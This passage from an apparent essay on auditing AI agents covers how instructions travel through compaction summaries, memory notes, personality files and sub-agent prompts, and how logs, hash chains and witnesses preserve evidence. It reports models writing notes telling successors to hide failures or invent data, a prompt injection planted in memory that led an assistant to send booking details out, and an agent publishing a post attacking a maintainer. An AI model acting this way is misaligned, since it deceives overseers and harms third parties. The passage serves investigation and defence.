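Chu cites two reports in which OpenAI describes finding self-written instructions in its own training runs. In one case, a model followed restrictions that its predecessor had invented. Other summaries contained instructions to hide failures or make up missing data without disclosing it. OpenAI flagged 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's for this, and later lowered the rate by improving how it graded the models' behaviour.

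### A summary the operator cannot read

A reader can find such a sentence only in a readable summary, which Codex no longer always produces. In an early version, the user typed a command and the model wrote its summary as an ordinary message. Bolin explains that by January 2026, Codex automatically called an OpenAI service once the conversation passed a set length. The service returns a shorter list of items that replaces the history. The list includes a compaction item with encrypted content, which Codex stores and sends back with later requests.

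OpenAI describes the compaction item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable". Some of the history may stay readable. In a sample response from OpenAI, the user's request for a web page for a dog petting cafe appears in plain text before the item. An operator can prove that a particular item was in a request and check whether two requests contain the same item, but neither check shows which instructions the item contains.

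The encrypted item can also hold tool descriptions. If a developer adds a tool partway through a conversation, OpenAI's automatic compaction saves the tool's description in the item, and the model can keep using the tool. If the developer triggers compaction explicitly, the item does not carry those tools forward, and the developer has to supply them again. The readable parts of two requests could therefore look alike even though the model had a tool in only one of them.

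OpenAI says developers can keep requests small by dropping everything before the latest compaction item. This doesn't harm the agent, but an operator who keeps only the last request of a run will have encrypted text in place of the earlier history. An operator who keeps every request can at least read what went into the summary. In a case like Yue's, the operator could confirm that the instruction was present before compaction, but could not tell whether it was still there afterwards. Asking the model to recite the summary would not reliably settle this, because the answer would be new model output and might leave something out.

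### Notes that agents keep

Memory carries text from one run to another. Claude Code has two forms of it, which Anthropic distinguishes by author. The user writes instructions in `CLAUDE.md`. Claude writes "auto memory", which consists of notes on build commands, debugging, the user's preferences and anything else it decides is worth saving. At the start of each session, Claude Code loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the notes' index file, whichever is shorter. Claude opens the more detailed notes when it needs them.

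An agent can draw on a whole working session to write one of these notes, including the user's corrections, error messages and files that other people wrote. The note is a line or two of plain text, and it records its source only if the agent writes it down. The March note about Harlow was like this. By default, the notes are stored in a folder outside the project, so the project's version control does not record changes to them.

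A file's name doesn't show who wrote each line, because users can edit Claude's notes and can ask Claude to add to `CLAUDE.md`. The `/init` command has the model draft a first `CLAUDE.md` from the project's code, and the draft may include instructions from files for other AI tools. If a user tells Claude to "always use pnpm, not npm", Claude saves the instruction in auto memory, alongside things it worked out for itself. To tell which rules a person approved, an auditor would have to know how each line got into the file.

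### From a web page into the system prompt

Security researchers at Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 demonstrated how a stranger's text can enter an agent's memory. They built a travel assistant with Amazon's Bedrock Agents service and turned on its memory feature. At the end of each session, a model summarised the user's goals and the assistant's actions. In later sessions, the service inserted the summary into the orchestration prompt, which tells the agent how to work.

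The user had the assistant read a web page containing instructions meant for the summarising model. The assistant's reply seemed normal, but the summary included the page's instructions under a topic the service had never requested. When the user returned several days later to book a trip, the assistant made the booking but also followed the stored instructions and sent the details to an outside address.

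The text first reached the assistant as a tool result and later came back as part of the system instructions. In OpenAI's ranking of roles, this would raise it from no authority to nearly the highest. An investigator who started with the later session would find the text in the system instructions and might reasonably assume the developer wrote it. The default summary prompt calls for details of the assistant's actions, so the page's address might appear elsewhere in the summary, but nothing would connect it to the planted text.

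The text could also remain in memory after the summary that introduced it is gone. Bedrock can keep memory for up to 365 days. When the model writes a new summary, Bedrock gives it the earlier ones, so it may copy a sentence from each summary into the next. An investigator would need records of earlier sessions to find where the sentence began. Bedrock can log the prompt and response of every model call, and the investigator could use those logs to find the summary where the text first appeared and the conversation it summarized.

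Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 said that this is "not a vulnerability in the Amazon Bedrock platform" and attributed it to prompt injection. The team had left Bedrock Guardrails, Amazon's optional filter, switched off. Amazon replied that the filter's policy against prompt attacks protects effectively.

### A personality file that the agent could edit

Another OpenClaw case from February 2026 involved a file whose text is public, though it is uncertain who wrote it. An agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a code change to matplotlib, a Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer, rejected the change, and a blog post attacking him then appeared on the agent's website. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment.

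Text files in an OpenClaw agent's workspace define how it behaves, according to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*. One of them, `SOUL.md`, describes the agent's personality. The operator of the agent Rathbun released its `SOUL.md`, and Shambaugh reprinted it in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The file calls the agent a "scientific programming God", tells it not to stand down when it is right, and tells it to support free speech. It ends by inviting the agent to update the file as it learns who it is.

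The operator did not know when the lines about standing down and free speech were added to the file or changed. Shambaugh found signs of two authors, since some lines have spelling mistakes and sound as if a person wrote them, while others resemble AI writing. The file requires the agent to tell the user about any change, which would make unnoticed edits less likely if the agent complied. The operator also reported that the agent had used Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, early on, so some of its ideas might have come from there.

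Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post without the operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that no agent was involved. He thinks the operator probably wrote several lines of the file and the agent added others, but he acknowledges that the operator could have made up the whole file. The agent published its own copy, which lacks the last several lines but otherwise matches, but the operator could also post to that blog.

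The file's edit history would help establish who wrote the two lines if it showed which program or person made each change. An investigator would need the requests sent to the model at the time to check whether it had those lines when it wrote the post. These requests may be hard to collect because the operator switched between models from several providers so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. Shambaugh had only the agent's activity on GitHub, the site where it submitted its code. His view that the file made a hostile response likely is reasonable, but testing it would require running the agent with and without the lines.

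Other harnesses also have a `SOUL.md` file but follow different conventions for it. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* lists the user as the author of `SOUL.md` in its Hermes Agent, although the program supplies a starter version if the file is missing.

### Tasks for other agents

A lead agent delegates part of its work to a sub-agent by writing it a prompt, and then uses the sub-agent's summary of what it did. Anthropic explains that a sub-agent in Claude Code works in a separate context window and returns only its summary and a small block of metadata. This keeps long files out of the lead agent's history. It also means that a restriction from the conversation may reach the sub-agent only if the lead agent includes it in the prompt.

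In another invented case at the dental supplier, the harness lets sub-agents delegate as well. An employee wants an updated list of contacts but does not want the agent to bother any customers.

| Author and reader | Prompt | The employee's restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Employee to lead agent | List the current contacts of these 30 customers. Don't write to any of them. | Stated |
| Lead agent to first sub-agent | Find the current contacts of these 30 customers from our records and public web pages. | Implied by the choice of sources |
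| First sub-agent to second sub-agent | Our records and the web disagree about Harlow Dental. Find out who their contact is now. | **Dropped** |

The second sub-agent has an email tool and writes to Harlow to ask. Its trace contains nothing suspicious, because it received a clear task and carried it out. The lead agent's prompt was also sensible, since an agent that used only records and web pages would not have emailed anyone. But the lead agent had replaced the employee's ban with an instruction about which sources to use. When the first sub-agent found that those sources disagreed, it had no information that the employee had ruled out asking Harlow.

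The problem is a missing sentence, so searching the second sub-agent's input would not reveal the cause. The investigator has to compare the three prompts in order, each with the one before it. This is possible only if the harness kept all three traces and a record of which model call started which sub-agent. If the lead agent compacted its history in the meantime, the employee's exact words may survive only in an earlier request.

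The reports that the agents send back can also omit the email. The second sub-agent might report that it asked Harlow and got a name. The first sub-agent might shorten this to "Harlow: contact confirmed", and the lead agent might give the employee a list of 30 confirmed contacts. The employee could then find out about the email only when Harlow mentions it.

Restoring the ban to the last prompt would probably have helped, but the model could still have ignored it. For rules that must hold, Anthropic recommends a hook that blocks the action whatever the model decides. The supplier could also have withheld the email tool from all the agents on the task. Correcting the prompts might not be enough for later runs, because Claude Code's sub-agents can keep their own memories. If the second sub-agent had saved a note that Harlow answers such questions by email, it might write to Harlow again the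 next month.

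## Recording the text that was sent to the model

To compare the employee's prompt with the two that the agents wrote, an investigator needs all three as the models received them. It is a common mistake to keep only the template behind a prompt and its version number, and not the text that filled the template's gaps. Suppose the dental supplier's prompt came from version 14 of a template with these lines:

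```
Send customer files only to the contact in the customer register.
Notes on this customer: {saved_notes}
```

A log entry of "customer-accounts, version 14" for the Tuesday call would identify the rule about the register, but would not show that the harness had filled the gap with the March note and the bookkeeper's address. The entry would be the same for every customer, including those whose files went to the right place.

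Storing the finished text means that an investigator doesn't have to rebuild the prompt. If the supplier logged only the values that filled the template's gaps, the investigator would need the code that the harness ran that day, which may have shortened a long note or skipped a line for some customers. The template's name and version are worth storing with the text because they let an engineer find every other call with the same faulty line.

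### A minimum record for each call

For each model call, an investigator of the Harlow email would want at least:

- every segment in order, with its full text or a way to retrieve it;
- the source and version of each segment, such as a file and its revision, a web address and the time of the visit, or the model call that wrote a note;
- the role of the message that carried it;
- a hash of its text, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes;
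- the tool definitions the model had for that call;
- the model and its settings;
- the parent call, meaning the one that started this agent or wrote its task;
- the output, including any tool calls.

An abridged record of the call that sent the file might look like this, with shortened hashes:

```
run 2210, call 7      parent: run 2209, call 3 (sorting agent)

   role     source                                      hash
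1  system   template customer-accounts, version 14      9c41...
2  system   note saved on 9 March in run 871, call 12   e07b...
3  user     project file, revision 58                   71fa...
4  user     task written in run 2209, call 3            b3d8...
5  tool     directory page, opened at 10:42             04ce...

tools     look_up_customer, open_page, send_email       66a0...
model     name and version, temperature 1.0
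output    send_email to the bookkeeper's address        d517...
```

Entries 1 and 2 have different sources, so they are separate segments even though they were parts of a single system message. Entry 2 gives only the last step in the note's history. The record of the March call would list what the agent had read before it wrote the note, so the investigator could go back another step if the supplier still had that record.

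The tool definitions need their own hash because the owner of an MCP server can change a tool's description without changing its name. Anyone who reruns the call will also need the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of tokens is. Like any log, the record is not evidence of which segment influenced the email.

### Recording in the harness, at a relay or at the provider

An operator can record requests inside the harness or at a relay service, which forwards requests and responses between the harness and the provider. The provider can also keep a record.

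| Place | What a record made there can include | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The source of each segment, tools that run locally, which agent started which | Text that a relay or the provider adds later |
| Relay | Requests and responses of every agent that uses it | Sources of segments, local tool runs, calls that bypass it, text the provider adds |
| Provider | The whole model input | Sources of segments, local tool runs, calls to other providers |

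The harness has the best information about where the text came from because it assembles the request. It should record the request just before sending it. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a hook in Claude Code can add text alongside the user's message or replace a tool's result before the model receives it. A log made when the user pressed Enter, or when the tool returned, would miss these changes. A hook can also replace the text of Claude's messages on the screen while the transcript and the model's context keep the original, so a screenshot is weak evidence of what was in the context.

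Logging inside the harness can also stop without anyone noticing. In Claude Code, a project's settings file can switch off log export unless the organisation's managed settings or the settings in force at launch fix that choice. Some companies use a script to supply the login details for their log server. Anthropic warns that if this script fails, the server receives nothing from the session until the script works again. By default, Claude Code sends its logs every five seconds, so a crash could lose the last few entries. A missing log entry therefore doesn't prove that the agent never made the call.

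A relay can log the traffic of many agents, so each team doesn't have to build its own logging. The relay described in LiteLLM's *OpenTelemetry v1* produces a tree of log entries for each request it handles. According to Boyu Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), a relay is well placed to record models, token counts and routing, but it cannot observe planning, retrieval or tools that run inside the application. This is a fairly modest account of what relays can do, although the article appears on the site of TrueFoundry, which sells one. In the Harlow case, a relay could store the system message containing the bookkeeper's address, but nothing in the message would connect that address to a note from March. Some relays change the traffic they forward, so a full record at those relays needs both the request that arrived and the one that left.

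The provider has the model input itself, including the parts that the operator's log lacks or holds only in encrypted form. But the operator can use this record only if the provider keeps it and shares it. If an agent switches between providers, as MJ Rathbun did, each provider has only part of the run.

When tracing is on and Claude Code connects directly to Anthropic's API, it sends an identifier with each model request and stores one from the reply, which links its own record to the trace on the server. It doesn't send the identifier to other companies' model services. By default, it also doesn't send one through a relay at a custom address, because some relays reject headers they don't recognise, but the operator can turn this on.

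If the supplier can record at only one point, the harness is the better choice, because nobody can reliably recover the sources of the segments from the finished request. Recording at a relay as well is a useful check on the harness. If the two records have different hashes for the same request, either something changed the text between them or one of the records is wrong.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

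OpenTelemetry is an open project that standardises how programs report on their own operation. Its basic unit is the span, an entry for one operation, such as a model call, with a start time, an end time and a set of named fields. The project's conventions for generative AI define fields for the text of a call, which OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists:

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `gen_ai.system_instructions` | Instructions that the program sends separately from the conversation |
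| `gen_ai.input.messages` | The conversation so far, including tool calls and results |
| `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | The tools available to the model |
| `gen_ai.output.messages` | The model's reply |
| `gen_ai.prompt.name` | The name of a prompt, such as `analyze-code` |

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises that recording software should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user opts in. With the default settings, an operator will typically get model names, durations and token counts, but none of the text. These records could show that a call was unusually long, but not which texts made it so.

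An auditor also has to know which field contains an instruction. System instructions are recorded in `gen_ai.system_instructions` only if the provider's API accepts them separately, and otherwise they are recorded among the messages. Codex sends its base instructions in a separate request field, but it sends its permissions message and the project's `AGENTS.md` rules as part of the conversation. An auditor who read only that field would find OpenAI's general rules and miss the project's rules.

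OpenTelemetry's schema for tool definitions leaves a larger gap. It requires only a type and a name, and OpenTelemetry recommends against recording descriptions and parameters by default because they can be long. The owner of an MCP server could plant an instruction in a tool's description, and a record of names alone would not show the change.

Even with full recording on, a message field may be incomplete, because the conventions allow the recording software to filter or shorten messages, though it must keep them in the order in which the program sent them. The messages in OpenTelemetry's examples have a role and content, but no field for the file or person they came from. Another field covers one kind of source, documents that a search retrieved, and gives an identifier and a relevance score for each. The operator would have to add fields for source, version and hash to complete the minimum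 record. Wang recommends keeping any such additions alongside the standard fields so that general-purpose tools can still read the record.

The conventions do record the model well. They have separate fields for the model that the program requested and the model that produced the response. In OpenTelemetry's examples, a request for `gpt-4` gets a response from `gpt-4-0613`. An investigator who reran the call months later with the name `gpt-4` might get a different model.

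The conventions could still change. The project moved them into a separate repository in June 2026, and according to Wang, they were still in development there as of 21 August and had no official release. Field names in older logs may differ, so each record should include the version of the conventions it follows.

### What Claude Code reports about its instructions

Claude Code has a hook event called `InstructionsLoaded`, which an operator can use to log instruction files. It fires when a `CLAUDE.md` file or a rule file in the `.claude/rules` folder enters the context, whether at launch or later. The operator's command then receives:

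- the file's path;
- its scope, which is user, project, local or managed by the organisation;
- the reason it loaded: the session started, the agent reached a lower folder, a path pattern matched, another file imported it, or Claude Code reloaded it after compaction;
- where relevant, the path of the file that triggered or imported it.

For a rule in the supplier's `customers` folder, the log would include the customer file that triggered it. If the command also recorded the time, the investigator could tell whether the rule loaded before the agent chose an address.

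The command does not receive the file's text or a hash of it. It could open the file and compute a hash, but Claude Code runs the command in the background, so someone might edit the file before the command reads it. Even without an edit, the hash might not match the text sent to the model, because Claude Code removes maintainers' comments and can cut long files short.

The event also doesn't fire when Claude Code reads `AGENTS.md` directly, though it does if a `CLAUDE.md` imports that file or is a link to it. Two colleagues could therefore have the same team rules in context but a log entry on only one of their machines. None of the event's scopes covers saved notes, so the March note would probably be missing too. The event also doesn't cover user messages, tool descriptions, tasks for sub-agents or text that other hooks add. Claude Code has a separate event for hooks, which records how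 many characters they added but not the text.

The operator can get the text by recording whole requests. Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes a setting, `OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES`, which is off by default. If it is set to `1`, Claude Code puts the system prompt, messages and tools of each request into a log entry, up to 60 KB. If it is set to `file:` followed by a folder, Claude Code writes the complete request to disk and logs the file's location. With either value, it blanks out the model's earlier reasoning.

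These entries have identifiers that let an investigator work back from an action. Since version 2.1.310, the entry for a tool call includes the ID of the model response that contained it. The entry for that response includes the ID of the request it answered. If Claude Code sent a request several times, each attempt has its own entry, and the response's entry identifies the attempt that succeeded. In the Harlow case, the investigator could trace the email back to the exact request behind it. Events from a sub-agent also include the ID of the agent that started or last resumed it, unless that was the main session, so the investigator could also follow a chain of delegated tasks.

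### Storing each segment once

A complete record can become very large, because each request repeats the conversation before it. Take a run of 200 calls whose opening request has 10,000 tokens, with 2,000 more in each request after that. If the operator stores every request whole, the total is

200 × 10,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 199) = 2,000,000 + 39,800,000 = 41,800,000 tokens.

Most of this is repetition. The harness could instead store each segment once, labeled by its hash. The record of a call would contain an ordered list of hashes, and an investigator could rebuild the request by looking up each one. The stored text would come to 10,000 + 199 × 2,000 = 408,000 tokens, the length of the last request.

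At roughly four bytes per token, that is 1.6 MB instead of 167 MB. If segments average 1,000 tokens, the 200 lists contain 41,800 entries in total, which adds about 1.3 MB with 32-byte hashes. The total is still less than a fiftieth of the original size. When compaction removes old messages from the request, their text stays in the store, so the operator keeps both the summary and the text it replaced.

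The saving depends on where the harness divides the text. If it treated the opening 10,000 tokens as a single segment and they included the time of day, it would have to store a new copy for every call, and the total would rise to about 2.4 million tokens. Giving the time its own segment avoids almost all of that increase.

Common tools do not always work this way. OpenTelemetry's `gen_ai.input.messages` field contains the whole conversation, so each span repeats the messages in earlier spans. Older versions of the conventions recorded each message as a separate event. Version 1.37 combined them because long conversations produced many small events that were hard to search and connect (Greptime, 2026). Claude Code's request files also contain the entire history each time. Its shorter log entries avoid this growth by cutting the text off at 60 KB, which is only about 15,000 tokens. In the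 example, every request from the fourth onwards would be incomplete.

### Secrets and personal data

Many operators will be reluctant to store any of this, because prompts can contain passwords, customer files and private messages. The Harlow trace would include an account file and a former employee's address. Copying them into a log creates another place they could leak from. OpenTelemetry leaves content out by default, citing its sensitivity and size. Operators can reduce the risk with redaction, separate storage or hashes, but each makes some part of an investigation harder.

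Redaction replaces sensitive text before storage. If the supplier's filter turned every email address into `[EMAIL]`, the investigator could not tell whether the note and the directory page had the same address, or whether the agent used either one. The filter could instead give each address a consistent stand-in, such as `[EMAIL-17]`, so that matches remain visible. Claude Code can similarly replace plugin names with a stable hash, so that a company can count the plugins without listing them. For MCP servers that users configure themselves, it records only the word "custom" by default, so two servers with different owners would look alike.

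Redacted text is also a poor basis for testing influence by rerunning a call. The model would receive `[EMAIL-17]` instead of the original address, and it might act differently for that reason alone. An operator who expects to rerun calls needs to keep the unredacted text somewhere.

Separate storage puts the content in another system, with its own access rules, and leaves a reference in the span. OpenTelemetry recommends it for production systems where volume or sensitivity is a concern. Engineers who monitor speed and errors then don't need to read customers' messages. An investigator can still get the full text, but needs permission for both systems and a working reference. The reference may not work if the upload failed or the content has a shorter retention period than the span. If the store keeps each segment once, deleting a customer's details from a segment also removes them from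 every call record that refers to it. Before the conventions moved, OpenTelemetry had not documented a common way to write the references, so an outside auditor may have to learn a new scheme for each operator.

Keeping only hashes exposes the least text, and it works well for files that are also stored elsewhere. The supplier could hash every revision of its project file to find the one used in the Tuesday call, provided it hashed the text in exactly the form the model received. But the operator can't identify the text from its hash if no copy survives, for example because the directory has updated its page or the agent has rewritten its note. A compaction summary or a task for a sub-agent may never have existed outside the request, so the operator should store derived instructions in full even if it keeps only hashes for its own files.

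A hash can also reveal a segment's text if the text is easy to guess. If a segment contained only an address, anyone with a list of the supplier's contacts could hash each address and look for a match. A keyed hash prevents this because nobody can compute the hashes to compare without the secret key. An outside auditor would then need the key or have to rely on the supplier to do the matching.

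## Detecting altered records, and who keeps and may read them

The supplier holds the log of the Tuesday call, and anyone with write access could have edited it after Harlow complained. Storing a hash beside each record offers little protection, because whoever edits a record can replace its hash too. A hash chain makes an edit harder to hide, because each record's hash depends on the previous one.

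### How a hash chain works

If H is a hash function and the records are numbered from 1, the hash of record *n* is

h(n) = H(h(n−1), record n)

The first record has no predecessor, so h(0) is a fixed value, such as a row of zeros. Here are three records from the Tuesday run, with invented, shortened hashes:

```
n   record                                        stored h(n)
1   agent opens the directory page                3fa2... = H(0000..., record 1)
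2   harness sends a request with the March note   b81c... = H(3fa2..., record 2)
3   agent emails the file to the bookkeeper       60d9... = H(b81c..., record 3)
```

Suppose an employee deletes the March note from record 2. An auditor who recalculates the hash gets 17e4..., which does not match the stored b81c.... If the employee has also replaced the stored hash with 17e4..., the mismatch moves to record 3, because H(17e4..., record 3) is c250... and the log still has 60d9.... Deleting all of record 2 or swapping it with record 1 also breaks the chain.

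Brian Kuan's halo-record, an open-source package that logs an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals, works this way. According to its documentation, PyPI's *halo-record*, the recorder puts the previous hash into each new record, converts the record to a standard form and hashes it with SHA-256. The standard form is needed because two programs may write the same fields in a different order, which would change the hash even if nobody had edited the record. Checking the chain requires no secret key, so Harlow could check it without the supplier's help if it had the file.

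However, Harlow might not learn much from the file, because halo-record stores only a hash and a redacted summary of an action's arguments. Zorz (2026) explains in *Halo-record* that the redaction looks for common patterns of secrets and personal data. If it removed the bookkeeper's address, an investigator would need a copy of the email from elsewhere to learn where the file went.

### Rebuilding the chain

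The employee who edited record 2 can also replace the last hash with c250.... Every link then matches, as if the March note had never been in the request. In a longer log, the employee would have to recalculate more hashes, but a computer can do that quickly.

If the latest hash is signed, only someone with the signing key can rebuild the chain without detection. A supplier that has the key can still rebuild the chain and sign it again. The GitHub documentation for hark, a small recording tool, states, "An operator-signed hash chain proves nothing against the operator."

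An auditor can catch the supplier only if somebody else has a copy of an old hash. In halo-record, a witness keeps that copy. It periodically receives the number of records and the latest hash. Suppose a witness stores "3 records, 60d9..." at noon on Tuesday, and by Friday the log has 400 records. An auditor recalculates the chain as far as the third record, gets c250... and knows that someone has changed at least one of the first three. The witness never had the original text, so the auditor can't get it from there, but the supplier can use a witness without showing it any customer data.

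The protection starts only when the witness receives a hash. If it collects one at noon each day, the supplier has until noon to rewrite the morning's records. Harlow would also have little reason to trust a witness run by the supplier. Kuan hopes to fund the project by running a hosted witness that customers recognise.

The supplier might also keep two chains from the start and show one to the auditor and the other to Harlow. Each would be consistent and could have a valid signature. A public transparency log, which anyone can read and to which its keeper may only add entries, prevents this if everyone checks against it. If the supplier has to post its hashes there, the auditor and Harlow can each compare their chain with the same published entries.

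The keeper of a public log could cheat too. One draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, therefore treats the keeper as untrusted. The keeper regularly signs a checkpoint, a single hash covering all records so far. Independent witnesses check that each checkpoint is consistent with earlier ones, add their own signatures and publish them somewhere the keeper does not control.

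The checkpoint in this draft is the top of a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs instead of in a line. For four records with hashes a, b, c and d, it is

top = H(H(a, b), H(c, d))

To prove that the third record is in the log, the supplier gives Harlow that record, the hash d and the combined hash H(a, b). Harlow calculates c from the record, then calculates the top hash and compares it with the signed checkpoint. In a log of a million records, the proof needs only about 20 hashes. With a simple chain, Harlow would have to read every later record to calculate the latest hash from its record, and those later records might concern other customers.

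### Records that were wrong when written

Even with an honest witness, a chain shows only that a record has not changed since the witness received a hash covering it, not that the record was true or complete when written. If the harness logged the Tuesday request before a hook added another instruction, the chain would preserve a version of the request that the model never received.

An outside witness can expose the deletion of a record that was already in the chain, but it can't prove that the log is complete, although the halo-record documentation claims it can. If the harness never recorded a call, the count and the hash are still correct. An investigator could find the gap only by comparing the log with another source, such as the supplier's mail server, which would still have the email to the bookkeeper.

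halo-record can also import records from other tools, including OpenTelemetry spans and the logs of relays. The chain then protects whatever was in those logs at the time of import. With OpenTelemetry's default settings, that would not include the prompt. The recorder tags each record with the way it was collected, so an auditor can at least tell imported records from those the package captured itself.

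*Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, notes that a signature cannot reveal changes made before signing. A harness that builds its record during a run should therefore sign at set checkpoints or when the run ends. Between checkpoints, the unsigned part can be edited without detection. The signer also supplies the timestamps, and can later dispute a signature by claiming that someone stole the key. The draft recommends outside timestamps or a transparency log where reliable timing or preventing such disputes matters.

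The draft also warns that an agent that controls its own recording can omit or falsify entries. To address this, hark runs the recorder outside the agent's process. The agent cannot write to the log and can reach the network only through the recorder. The supplier can still misconfigure the recorder, but a planted instruction can't make the agent switch it off.

### The draft format for agent conversations

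Birkholz and colleagues want a single format for the records of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and other agents, whose native logs all differ. A record contains information about the session and the model, followed by a list of entries, which can be messages, tool calls, tool results, reasoning or system events. A signed envelope encloses the whole record, and a separate field names the program that made the record, so that a reader can judge the recorder separately from the agent.

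The format would preserve the Harlow run without clearly identifying the sources of its instructions. A message entry can have only the type "user" or "assistant", and "user" covers people, other agents and, elsewhere in the draft, system input. The company's prompt, the project file and the sorting agent's task could therefore all have the same type as text a person entered. The draft also defines no field for the tool descriptions the model received. It allows extra fields, so a harness could add the source of each segment, but two companies might do this differently, and an auditor would have to learn both methods to compare their records.

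The draft expired on 29 August 2026, and its future is unclear. Drafts last six months unless someone updates them. A separate IETF draft already uses the expired draft's format for the internal trace of an agent session. The IETF draft *Agent Action Receipts* (2026) lists at least seven other competing proposals for signed or chained agent records. One of them, Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail* (2026), combines a SHA-256 hash chain with optional signatures and is aimed at the EU's AI Act.

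Few agents seem to have any of this protection yet. Wang and colleagues found that the 71 works they reviewed rarely reported tamper-evident traces, although the selection was not exhaustive. Kuan told Zorz that halo-record's users are mostly engineers and security researchers trying it out.

### How long the text survives

If the supplier did not keep its own requests, it can ask the model's provider for them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes the terms that applied in May 2025. Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies, and otherwise as the law required. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers zero-retention agreements, under which they stored no data by default unless the law required it.

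Thirty days is a short retention period for an agent with a memory. The Harlow agent saved its note on 9 March. If it sent the email in June, the provider might still have the June request containing the note, but it would have deleted the March call that showed where the agent got the address. To trace saved notes, an operator has to keep the record of the call that wrote each note for at least as long as the agent can load the note.

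Once the supplier's and the provider's copies are both gone, the investigator may still have:

- the saved note, with a date but perhaps no source;
- the project file's revisions;
- the email on the mail server, which proves that the company's account sent it;
- times, model names and token counts from ordinary monitoring;
- encrypted reasoning or compaction items, if the harness saved them.

The investigator could build a plausible version of the request from these, but could not show that the model received it. Rerunning the agent on that reconstruction would test only the influence of the reconstructed text.

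Some records may be missing even when an investigation starts quickly. Kuan noted that after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the company could recover only some of the attacking agent's logs.

Ezell and colleagues propose that developers and deployers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it if an investigation needs more time. Logs from agents that can spend money or use people's accounts would be kept longer from the start. Ezell and colleagues accept that zero retention may prevent a thorough investigation, and suggest strict rules on who is eligible for zero retention, which could at least reduce misuse.

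Keeping everything for longer conflicts with privacy law, which favors deleting personal data. A hash chain can make the conflict worse, since deleting a customer's details from a record breaks the chain. The supplier can avoid this by storing the text separately and putting only its hash in the chained record. It can then delete the text without breaking the chain.

### Legal duties to keep logs

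The EU's AI Act has logging rules for high-risk AI systems. Under the Act, the "provider" is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, or into service under its own name. The "deployer" is the organisation that uses the system. A company that builds an agent for its own staff could be both. The firm that supplies the underlying model is a third party unless it also built the agent.

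The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, monitoring the system after its release, and monitoring its operation. Under Article 19, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep the logs that are under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Deployers must also keep logs for at least six months under Article 26(6), according to BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's compliance guide.

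None of these duties applies yet. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but shortly before then the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) delayed these duties without changing the text of Articles 12, 19 and 26. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and 2 August 2028 for systems that come under product safety law. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the Annex III fields. An agent that sends account files to dental practices probably falls outside them, so the supplier might never have to keep a log under these articles.

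The Act does not make clear whether the agents it covers must log prompts. Article 12 mentions input data only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the input that led to a match. Birkholz and colleagues cite that clause as a requirement to record prompts, but it applies only to those biometric systems. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* says the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record.

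There is still a reasonable argument that prompts belong in the log. If an agent ranks job applicants and one CV contains a hidden instruction to put its author first, a log of times, tool names and rankings would satisfy a narrow reading of Article 12, but nobody could use it to identify the hidden instruction as a risk. A provider who wanted to log less could reply that the legislators named input data where they wanted it logged. Technical standards might settle the question, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, was ready.

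The amendment could also narrow the duty for AI in regulated products. By 2 August 2027, the Commission is to specify where product law already gives equivalent protection, and it may limit the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 in those cases. This could affect the logging duty in Article 12 and the provider's duty to keep logs in Article 19, but not the deployer's duty in Article 26.

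A provider's duty to keep logs also covers only those it controls, and the complete model input exists only on the model company's server. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The agreement could include access to the recorded model input, though the article does not mention it.

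Birkholz and colleagues also compare rules from outside the Act, some of which apply in the United States:

| Rule | Who it covers | Minimum retention | What it requires on prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP, with federal memorandum M-21-31 | Cloud services for US federal agencies | 12 months active, then 18 months in cold storage | None that the draft identifies |
| PCI DSS | Organisations that handle payment cards | 12 months, with 3 immediately available | Separate guidance advises logging enough to audit prompt inputs, "where possible" |
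| ETSI TS 104 223, a European technical specification | AI systems | None that the draft identifies | A log of changes to system prompts |

The payment card guidance comes closest to what is needed for the Harlow investigation, although it is only advice and PCI DSS is an industry standard, not a statute. A log of prompt edits kept under the ETSI rule would show a change to the company's prompt but would not include the March note or the directory page. The draft recommends keeping records for at least 12 months, which would meet most of the retention periods it cites but not the full federal one.

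### What investigators need

Ezell and colleagues start with three kinds of cause that an investigator may have to tell apart. A system factor is part of how the agent was built, such as its training, system prompt or harness. A contextual factor comes from the task, the tools or the information the agent encounters, such as a planted instruction. A cognitive error is the agent's failure to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. In the Harlow case, the old directory page would be a contextual factor, and failing to apply the company's rule about the register would be a cognitive error.

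For each kind of evidence, they distinguish what belongs in an incident report from what developers and deployers should keep for investigators:

| Evidence | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
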